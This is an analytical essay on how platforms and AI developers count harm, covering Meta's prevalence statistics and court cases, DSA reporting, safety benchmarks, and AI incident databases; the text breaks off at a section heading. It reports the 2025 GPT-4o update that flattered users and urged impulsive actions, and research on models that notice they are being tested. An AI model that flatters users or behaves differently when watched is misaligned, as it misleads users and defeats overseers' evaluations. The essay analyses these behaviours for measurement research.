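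In March 2026, an Instagram data scientist told a New Mexico jury that content banned under Meta's rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on the platform. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that jurors asked why teenagers still see it. At that rate, a teenager who saw 2,000 posts a week would see seven banned ones on average. The jurors could therefore be right to expect most teenagers to see banned content, even if it is as rare as the data scientist said.

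### Who writes the rulebook

Meta compares prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. The comparison explains the sampling well and resembles Kasirzadeh's analogy with greenhouse gases. But nitrogen dioxide is the same gas from one year to the next, whereas what counts as rule-breaking content depends on the current rules. Meta both writes those rules and publishes the measurement.

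In January 2025 Meta narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. It also said its systems would keep looking for the most serious violations but wait for user reports before acting on milder ones. It later reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by roughly half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while prevalence was largely unchanged for most problem areas.

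SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that these figures are not comparable with earlier ones. It argues convincingly that posts which broke the old rules but not the new ones no longer count, so prevalence could stay flat while people saw more of the content that the old rules banned. SMEX also argues that prevalence looks low because Meta now searches for fewer violations. That is mistaken if Meta samples views in the way it describes, because labellers would still find the posts that the systems had stopped looking for, and weaker enforcement would tend to raise prevalence.

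On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called both increases small. They are small in absolute terms, but the second is a relative increase of nearly 40% from the midpoint of the earlier range.

SMEX's point about the halved mistakes is stronger. A company that removes 1,000 posts and gets 10% wrong makes 100 mistakes. If it removes 500 posts with the same error rate, it makes 50. The number of mistakes has the same weakness as the number of removals, and precision would be more informative.

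Meta could settle much of the dispute by labelling the same sample of views under both the old and new rules. Developers who use software to score chatbot outputs against a written policy have the same problem whenever the policy changes.

Even rules that don't change may cover only part of the harm. In *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?*, the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, cites its analysis of Instagram posts with well-known suicide and self-harm hashtags. One post in eight promoted suicide or self-harm and clearly broke Instagram's rules. On the charity's broader definition, 48% were likely to harm young people, partly because recommendations could show them one such post after another. The 48% depends on a campaigning organisation's judgement, and posts with those hashtags are not typical of Instagram. But if the charity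 is even roughly right, the gap between one in eight and nearly one in two is large enough to matter.

### Asking users instead

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers asked a random sample of users about bad experiences, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. They called the survey BEEF, after their *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework*. According to its slides, which later became a court exhibit (Meta, 2024), an existing survey, TRIPS, focused on experiences that violated policy, but users also have bad experiences for other reasons.

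BEEF covered 22 issues. Each respondent answered questions about five, chosen at random, and could answer "yes" in the last seven days, "yes" longer ago, or "no". Anyone with a recent bad experience then got follow-up questions about one such experience, including how often it had happened, what emotions they felt and how long the feeling lasted, none of which prevalence measures.

One question in Instagram's questionnaire asked whether other people's posts had made the respondent feel worse about themselves. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said this had happened in the last week. More boys than girls of that age said that someone had bullied them (14.4% against 8.6%). A holiday photo can make somebody feel worse without breaking any rule, so moderators would have no reason to remove it. Critics of counting have this sort of diffuse harm in mind, and Instagram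 measured it by asking users.

The survey's broadest result was that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the previous week. This figure doesn't measure serious harm, because the issues included app crashes, too many adverts and a feeling that too few people saw one's posts. The share who had experienced at least one of the 22 issues was probably higher, because each respondent answered questions about only five.

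The results for particular issues are more useful. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reported from a court filing that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 told Meta they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. This can be consistent with Meta's low prevalence figures, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey gives a share of people. If each user sees 2,000 posts in a week and exposures are independent, a prevalence of roughly 0.01%, or about one view in 9,500, is enough for 19% of users to see at least one such image that week.

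The remaining differences are about what each method can find. A user may not want to see an image that the rules permit. A sample of posts in people's feeds would miss direct messages. Respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances said that this happened in direct messages 68.6% of the time, and nearly always from strangers.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Only 67.5% of BEEF respondents finished the survey and gave their age, so the results by age leave out about a third of the sample. Respondents may also misremember which week something happened. But it is hard to find out whether a post made someone feel worse without asking them. The researchers also gave the survey to a *holdout group*, users who had not received recent changes meant to improve the app. Compared with this group, users of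 the ordinary app reported fewer disturbing violent images and fewer problems with posting, but more worries about privacy. Comparing the groups cancels the biases in self-reports that both share, but not every bias.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes a Meta researcher who wrote that staff had to delete survey data for "policy/legal reasons" and were "not allowed to ask about emotions in surveys anymore". Mosseri told the court that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had BEEF data. If the researcher was right, Meta neglected a diffuse harm because survey answers about it were a legal risk, not because it was hard to count.

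### What the 2026 trials added

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over harm to children went to trial in February 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former safety leader at the company, presented Meta's BEEF survey to the jury, and Meta's lawyers challenged its credibility, according to Particle's *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*. In August, Béjar also testified at a federal trial in Oakland, California. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports testimony there that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged. Some of that gap probably arises because the studies counted people who had harmful experiences, while Meta published the share of views that included harmful content. A company that publishes only the share of views should still expect parents to misread it.

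Meta settled in the second week of the Oakland trial, denying all wrongdoing, so the court made no finding about the studies. New Mexico's case produced a verdict and a detailed judgment.

The New Mexico jury had to quantify a diffuse harm. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. No one had to identify the 75,000 teenagers. The number depends on an estimate of what people would have done with better information, although it looks like a count of incidents.

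In August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta had also created a public nuisance. The court found that Meta's reports on prevalence were not enough to inform the public of the risks to young users, partly because users had to go through several menus to reach them. It also relied on an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems are. That is a fair description of removals and the proactive rate, but less fair of prevalence, which by Meta's account includes content that nobody detected. Lubin also concluded that a teenager can't learn from the reports how many users encounter suicide content or sexual exploitation. He is right about that, because prevalence is a share of views and doesn't show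 how many users saw the content.

The court used population-wide statistics to assess the harm itself. Zachary Ward, an expert in health decision science, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. The estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's platforms. Ward based it on a 2023 state survey and adjusted only for the confounding factors that the survey recorded, so other differences between heavy and light users could have inflated it. Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes these harms. The court called their approach too restrictive and accepted Ward's.

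As remedies, the state wanted changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms and a monitor to oversee child safety. The judge refused the first request as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and criticised the second in similar terms. Instead, the order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stops most notifications at night and during school hours, and requires Meta to improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5%.

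This is one of the clearest examples of countability affecting what happens to a diffuse harm. The court accepted population estimates as evidence that the harm existed, but for the remedy it chose rules whose breach it could recognise. Another reason for this choice was that the judge thought an order about algorithms would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The settlement in Oakland has a similar emphasis, although the parties negotiated its terms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes a daily time limit, an overnight lockout and hidden like counts.

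### Exposure multiplied by effect

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested whether flagged posts account for most of the harm from content about COVID-19 vaccines. They compared links that Facebook's fact-checking partners had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still made readers more sceptical of the vaccine.

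They estimated the effect of seeing each link, multiplied it by the number of views, and added up the results. For a group of links, the average effect per user is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\, e_i$$

where $v_i$ is the number of views of link $i$, $e_i$ is the change in vaccination intentions caused by one view, and $N$ is the number of US Facebook users, about 233 million.

The effects came from two survey experiments with 18,725 participants in total. In the first, seeing a single piece of vaccine misinformation lowered people's stated intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. In the second, which used a wider range of true and false headlines, a headline's effect depended on how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was dangerous, not on whether it was false. Allen and colleagues then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links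 that circulated in the first three months of 2021.

Links flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 per user. This was 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links in that period. At 1.5 points per view, flagged links would have lowered vaccination intentions by roughly 0.056 points per user, close to the full model's estimate of 0.05. Unflagged sceptical links did less damage per view, but far more people saw them, and they lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times the model's estimate for flagged links.

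Many of the unflagged links came from mainstream news outlets. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in a headline that officials were investigating why a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting the vaccine. More than 50 million people saw the story on Facebook, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged misinformation combined. The headline was accurate, but it had great potential for harm because readers could take one death of unknown cause as evidence about their own risk.

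The calculation depends on several assumptions. A headline in a survey has to affect people about as much as the same headline in a busy feed. The predicted effects have to be right for thousands of links that the experiments never tested. Effects also have to add up, so that a tenth sceptical story does as much as the first. If repeated exposure has diminishing effects, the 46-fold gap shrinks, because unflagged stories were the ones people saw repeatedly. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do. If everyone had acted on those intentions, a 2.28-point drop would mean about 5.3 million fewer vaccinations among the 233 million users, but some people who change their answer in a survey would still make the same decision about vaccination.

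Some of these errors affect both groups of links, so the ratio is more reliable than either total. Even if the study had overestimated the effect of the unflagged links tenfold, they would still have done more than four times as much damage as the flagged ones.

The data leave out most photos, videos and posts without links, where false claims may have been more common. They also record views after Facebook had reduced the spread of flagged posts, so fact-checking may partly explain why there were so few. We therefore can't tell from the study how much harm misinformation would have done if Facebook had left it alone. The study does show that a low count of flagged content was a poor guide to the harm that remained.

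### Counts and risk assessments in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report their moderation decisions and assess wider risks. Under Article 17, a platform must give a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the European Commission collects these statements in a public database. Under Article 15, platforms must also publish regular reports that include indicators of the "accuracy" of automated moderation.

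The Act doesn't define accuracy. In technical use, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, which is a useless measure when violations are rare. If 0.05% of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99.95% accurate. Wei and colleagues argue that the Act should be read as requiring precision and recall. Otherwise each platform can choose whichever test and dataset make it look best.

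Raw counts from the database can be misleading. The Molly Rose Foundation analysed about 12.2 million decisions that six platforms made on suicide and self-harm content between September 2023 and April 2024. Pinterest made 74% of them, TikTok 24%, and Facebook and Instagram about 1% each. The charity credits Pinterest and TikTok for this and concludes that Meta is failing to do enough.

Counts of moderation decisions are hard to interpret on their own. When Pinterest finds a bad image, its software searches for other copies, so one judgement can produce many decisions. In a one-week sample, 23% of the posts Pinterest acted on had been up for at least a year, so some of its high total came from clearing a backlog. Of the posts each platform acted on, TikTok dealt with 94.4% on the day they appeared, compared with 67% for Facebook. Those percentages are a better guide to how long users might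 have seen the posts, but they also leave out posts that nobody found.

Meta's own figures are inconsistent, which is a better reason to worry about it. The charity used Europe's share of users to estimate how many of the removals in Meta's voluntary global reports for early 2024 were European. The EU database contained only 7.6% of the expected number of decisions for Facebook and 8.5% for Instagram. European users may post less of this material than others, but probably not as little as a twelfth as much. Differences in how Meta records decisions could explain the gap, but an outside auditor would have to check whether they do.

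Article 34 requires the same platforms to assess *systemic risks* at least once a year, including effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommendation systems and other design choices contribute. This duty does not depend on individual violations. On paper it covers diffuse and cumulative harm, and a platform can't satisfy it just by showing that it removed a lot of posts.

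Platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of non-profit organisations, reviewed them in 2025. It found that they concentrated on user content, paid too little attention to risks from platform design, and gave outsiders too little data to check whether the companies' countermeasures worked. Many of the coalition's members campaign for stricter regulation, so they are not neutral, but their complaint about missing data is easy to check against the published reports. The law required the companies to assess diffuse harm, but their assessments dealt largely with content, which their existing systems were built to measure.

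### The case for counting by rules

Written rules let people know in advance what they may post, though critics of prevalence sometimes write as if a rulebook were only an excuse to ignore harm. Reviewers can also check each other's decisions against the rules, and users can appeal a removal by showing that their post didn't break any. Wei and colleagues treat each wrongful removal as an interference with freedom of expression and each missed violation as a failure to protect people from discrimination. Reporting precision and recall separately shows which of these mistakes a platform makes more often. In testimony reported in PBS's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*, Mosseri described a similar balance between trying to be safe and trying to "censor as little as possible".

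Removing posts according to their estimated harm would lose these protections. The *Chicago Tribune* story had a large effect mainly because tens of millions of people saw it, which its editors couldn't have known when they wrote the headline. The same words on a local blog would have had almost no effect. A platform that removed the story for lowering vaccination rates would have suppressed accurate news because of the conclusions readers drew from it, and the newspaper would have had no rule to cite in an appeal.

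This is a strong argument for removing posts only under rules, but a weaker one for measuring only what the rules forbid. Facebook could have estimated the story's effect, left it up, and shown readers how many people had received the vaccine safely. Measuring such effects still carries a risk, because a company that can calculate which true stories put people off vaccines will come under pressure to bury them. It can do that by adjusting a ranking algorithm, which gives the publisher no decision to appeal.

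## Flagged outputs in tests of language models

The developer of a language model can write its own test requests, send them to the model before release and count how often it responds badly, whereas a platform has to judge whatever its users post. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test requests with a rule for scoring the replies.

### From a prompt to a percentage

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines one benchmark, AIR 2024, in detail. Its designers took their list of harms from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts and people reviewed them. To give an invented example, a prompt might ask for an anonymous letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving away.

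The tester sends the prompt to the model with no prior conversation and records the reply. Another model, GPT-4o, scores the reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 0 for harmful compliance. The main result is the percentage of replies that score 1, so a reply that expresses hesitation and then suggests a few menacing phrases counts the same as a finished letter.

Every step relies on an assumption. The list of harms is complete only if regulators and companies have already named everything that matters. The wording of the prompts has to resemble what people with bad intentions type. The average gives failures on all prompts equal weight, as if they were equally bad.

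The judge's labels also have to match people's. For AIR 2024, Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would give agreement on half the replies, 0.86 means agreement on 93% of them. That is good, but a small error rate matters more as models get safer. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, the reported failure rate is about 4%, and three quarters of the flagged replies are harmless.

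Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it does in use, and this assumption is getting harder to defend. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test scores for it.

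Most benchmarks report one of three metrics. An *adversarial prompt*, in the first row of the table, is one written to get around a model's safety training.

| Metric | What it reports | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of adversarial prompts that draw an output judged harmful | The collected attacks resemble the ones the model will face |
| Refusal rate | Share of prompts that the model declines | Declining prevents the harm |
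| Toxicity score | A classifier's rating of how offensive a text is, often from 0 to 1 | Equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of harm |

The refusal rate and the rate of harmful outputs don't add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something useless. Refusing a harmless request is also a fault, so developers measure over-refusal separately. Yu and colleagues point out that a fall in toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve users' exposure to harm, since it is unknown how the scale relates to real outcomes.

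The distrustful user whom Li and colleagues imagine would not worsen an assistant's results on the first two metrics, and probably not on the third, because the user never asks for anything a model should refuse and the replies are polite.

### What 210 benchmarks test

To find out how common these habits are, Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial". They coded the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing at about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each coding.

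| Finding | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses predefined, fixed test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a binary proportion, such as pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity and gives a principled reason for them | 14 | 7% |

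Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist but a weaker way to estimate how common each kind is, so the percentages are approximate.

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test for risks that researchers already know about and understand. That share doesn't measure how many benchmarks test for harms that are easy to count, because a well-understood harm can still be diffuse. For example, some of the 170 look for bias, which is often a diffuse harm, by putting different demographic groups into the same sentence template. Of the other 40, 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers anticipate, five test for problems already familiar elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and two can reveal behaviour that nobody expected.

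The figures on single exchanges and severity are more relevant. A test that ends after one message can't detect a harm that develops over twenty. If a test counts flagged outputs without grading their severity, a model that swears in a hundred replies scores worse than one that helps a single person build a weapon.

Yu and colleagues argue that the weaknesses compound because a safety score is a proxy for a proxy. Researchers represent a harm, such as harassment, with a set of prompts and then reduce the model's replies to a number. Each step can lower *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. If three links connect the score to the harm in a simple linear chain, each with a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the score and the harm is 0.7³, or about 0.34.

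Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could improve its score on such a benchmark by building a more capable model, without doing any work on safety.

### From refusal rates to exposure

A benchmark's designers decide how many prompts to write about each harm, and real users don't follow their proportions. Yu and colleagues therefore weight each failure rate by how often the subject comes up in practice:

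$$\text{expected failures per query} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. The table shows the expected failures per million queries that their formula gives for two models from 2024.

| Category | Share of real queries | Claude 3 Opus: refusal rate | Claude 3 Opus: failures | Llama 3 8B: refusal rate | Llama 3 8B: failures |
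|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 11 | 90.0% | 50 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 126 | 82.2% | 249 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 18,502 | 80.2% | 11,741 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 1,359 | 79.3% | 1,635 |
| All four | | | about 20,000 | | about 13,700 |

Users ask for sexual content 7.5 times as often as violent content, so a model that refused 90% of both kinds of request would still produce 7.5 times as many failures on sexual requests.

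They also write that systems with similar scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the risk they imply. The large gaps in their figures are between categories, not models, so the figures don't support this claim. Such a gap is easy to construct, though. If a company puts the same model into an office tool that gets a tenth as many of these requests, expected failures fall tenfold and the benchmark score stays the same.

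Contrary to their claim, the method does not always preserve the ranking of models, although it does within a category. Across the whole benchmark, which covers many more harms than these four, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. But on the four categories combined, Opus has nearly 50% more failures than Llama because it was more willing to write about sex.

Whether that makes Opus less safe depends on severity, which the formula leaves out. Llama has over four times as many self-harm failures as Opus. If one of those is more than about 160 times as bad as a failure in any other category, Opus is the safer model. Someone comparing a sexual story written for an adult with encouragement to a suicidal teenager might well accept that ratio. The calculation also assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse the benchmark's mostly machine-written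 ones.

In a second example, on copyright, Yu and colleagues do include severity. They start from an attack success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and assume that 1% of queries are attempts to get round the safety training. They estimate that about 2 in 1,000 alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit. A platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries would then face about 0.4 lawsuits a year. At a typical court award of $31,591, the expected annual cost is about $13,000, which they round to $10,000.

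But that award is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, and calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. Awards ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. If they follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about $400,000 and the expected bill is more than ten times higher. Most of the expected loss comes from a few very large awards, which a count of failures does not reveal.

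### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, who were not involved in this case.

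Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It had to choose between acting on good test results and acting on the testers' vague unease, and it decided to launch the model.

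Another count probably contributed to the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

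By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and planned an early-testing phase for volunteers.

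Critics of counting can fairly cite this episode as a case where favourable figures outweighed an accurate warning that had no figure attached. It is weaker evidence that the harm was hard to count. Yu and colleagues list sycophancy among the surprises that Perez and colleagues found in 2023 with tests written by language models, so researchers could measure it about two years before the update. OpenAI had no rule requiring such a test before release.

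The discovery was also unusually fast. The change was abrupt, and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same shift had come in twenty small steps over a year, each version would have felt much like the last, and I suspect testers would have had less to object to.

### Scoring whole conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit that includes tests for sycophancy. An investigator model plays the user in about 4,100 sessions, each of which can contain dozens of conversations. The investigator can invent a setting, rewind and try again. A judge model then scores each transcript on several dozen qualities, including the encouragement of delusions and sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition".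 Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

This test scores whole sessions on a graded scale, so it avoids two of the most common limits that Yu and colleagues found. The audit also scores whether a model supports users' flourishing and their independence in making decisions, which is close to Li and colleagues' concern. But another model plays the user, so the audit can't show whether a person's judgement gets worse. The scores are also averages over every scenario, including many where flattery would be unlikely, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic also lists very long interactions among the audit's blind spots.

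A model's replies can depend heavily on how the conversation began. In another test, not specifically about sycophancy, Anthropic had newer models take over conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A test that starts every conversation afresh can't measure how well a model recovers from earlier bad replies.

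Anthropic has also looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports that an automatic classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate doesn't show that Claude flattered people most on these subjects. The unit is still one conversation, so someone who brings the same quarrel to Claude every evening for a month adds thirty to the total. Researchers would have to follow people over time to learn how a month of such conversations affected them.

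For harmful requests, Anthropic reports both single-turn and multi-turn results, which can move in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records better multi-turn results on biological weapons and worse ones on surveillance and influence operations. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found multi-turn behaviour similar to the previous model's, but added that some replies about harm reduction were longer and more detailed than they should have been. Written comments can record this kind of problem when a pass rate would miss it.

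### Bias that no single answer reveals

A judge can read every word of a model's output and still miss some harms. Yu and colleagues quote a bias benchmark question that describes a doctor's two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which patient has had healthy habits recently. A model passes if it replies that there isn't enough information. A model trained to give that reply may still treat the two patients differently when it isn't asked to compare them.

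Casper and colleagues' example of subtle bias draws partly on Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave language models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English without mentioning race. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although their open statements about Black people were much more favourable. Training on human preferences widened the gap between the open and covert stereotypes.

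The gap between open hostility and covert bias can widen just because the open hostility shrinks. The result is therefore good evidence that a method can reduce the failure people count while leaving a subtler one in place, but not that the training made the subtler one worse. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

A standard judge would miss this bias because it appears only when answers are compared. Suppose a model reads 500 pairs of job applications that differ only in dialect. It recommends an interview for 62% of the applicants who write in the standard dialect and 55% of the others. Every recommendation is courteous and defensible, so the measured failure rate is zero. The harm is the gap of 7 percentage points. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1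 to 13 points, and with 5,000 pairs it would narrow to roughly 5 to 9.

That comparison is as automatic and repeatable as any refusal test. The tester only has to choose the right unit and suspect in advance that dialect might matter.

### The case for pass or fail

A company deciding whether to release a model has to turn the evidence into a yes or no. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, its safety evaluations could stop a launch, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception, which had no pass mark, more to track progress. A week before a launch, a threshold the company set in advance is harder to dismiss than a tester's unease.

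Pass/fail tests also take few resources. A developer can run the same thousand prompts on every version of a model, see within hours whether a change made the model fail more often, and compare the result with other companies' models. Yu and colleagues concede that the richer methods they recommend, such as research with affected communities, take resources that many researchers don't have. They also want benchmarks to include confidence intervals and a full record of the judge and its settings, since a score can be repeated only if the next tester can use the same judge.

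A model can pass a test without a single failure and still do a lot of harm in use. If it fails none of 1,000 representative prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. On a service with a million such requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures. Testing more prompts would help, but Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that it could not feasibly run enough audit sessions to characterise them well.

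Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This works for a test built from ordinary requests. But adversarial prompts are much rarer in real use than in a benchmark, as their calculations show, so the failure rate per query will often be lower in use than in the test.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence also risks blocking updates that are fine. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates felt slightly off to some testers but turned out to be fine. If there were many, launching in April 2025 was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. To find out how much weight the testers' doubts deserve, OpenAI would have to record each one and check later whether it was right.

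## Incident databases and laws triggered by incidents

Some failures come to light only once people are using a system. Public databases collect these cases as *AI incidents*, roughly defined as events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or nearly did. A few recent laws also require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Both the databases and the laws depend on someone recognising that an incident has happened.

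### How a harm becomes an entry

In 2025, an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, recorded the case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later classified it as a loss of rights and freedoms for the student and an erosion of due process for society.

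Several people have to act before a harm becomes an entry like this. Someone notices it, and a journalist or a court reports it. Someone else submits the report to a database, an editor decides whether it meets the definition of an incident, and a coder assigns it to a category. If nobody had called the police to the school near Baltimore, the system would have made the same error, but there would probably be no entry.

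The losses at each step multiply. Suppose victims notice a certain harm half the time, journalists or courts report one noticed case in fifty, and somebody submits half of those reports. Then one case in 200 reaches an editor. If victims can't identify the harm in their own case, hardly any cases get past the first step, however careful the editors are.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports. The database launched in 2020 and was inspired by aviation safety databases. Anyone can submit a media report through a web form, and contributors may record a harm if there is a "plausible argument" that it occurred. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event. By March 2025 the database had 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful, mainly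 current or former editors, had sent in hundreds. What those few people read probably has a considerable effect on which incidents are included. Companies rarely supply missing details. Since the database began asking them for official responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one.

The coder then has to decide what kind of harm occurred. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between coders but did not remove it. CSET's framework also requires a direct link between the system's behaviour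 and the harm (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). A chatbot user's loneliness would not meet this requirement until somebody had established that the chatbot caused it.

### Sudden events and series of events

Researchers mostly draw on three databases, which define an incident differently.

| Database | What counts as an incident | How cases get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | People submit reports and editors review them |
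| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | People submit reports and editors review them |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm | Software gathers news reports and groups them |

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues read both the AIID and AIAAIC definitions as requiring a single event. Taken literally, AIAAIC's word "sudden" would also exclude every slow harm. Its editors don't seem to apply it that strictly, since one of the AIAAIC records that Jiao and colleagues used has a date range of several years. The OECD's definition clearly allows for cumulative harm, because it covers a series of events, none of which has to be harmful alone.

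The OECD monitor is also much larger. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds of them (6,129) came only from the OECD monitor. The wider definition may have contributed, but software can also process far more news stories than editors can by hand.

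### Hard cases for editors

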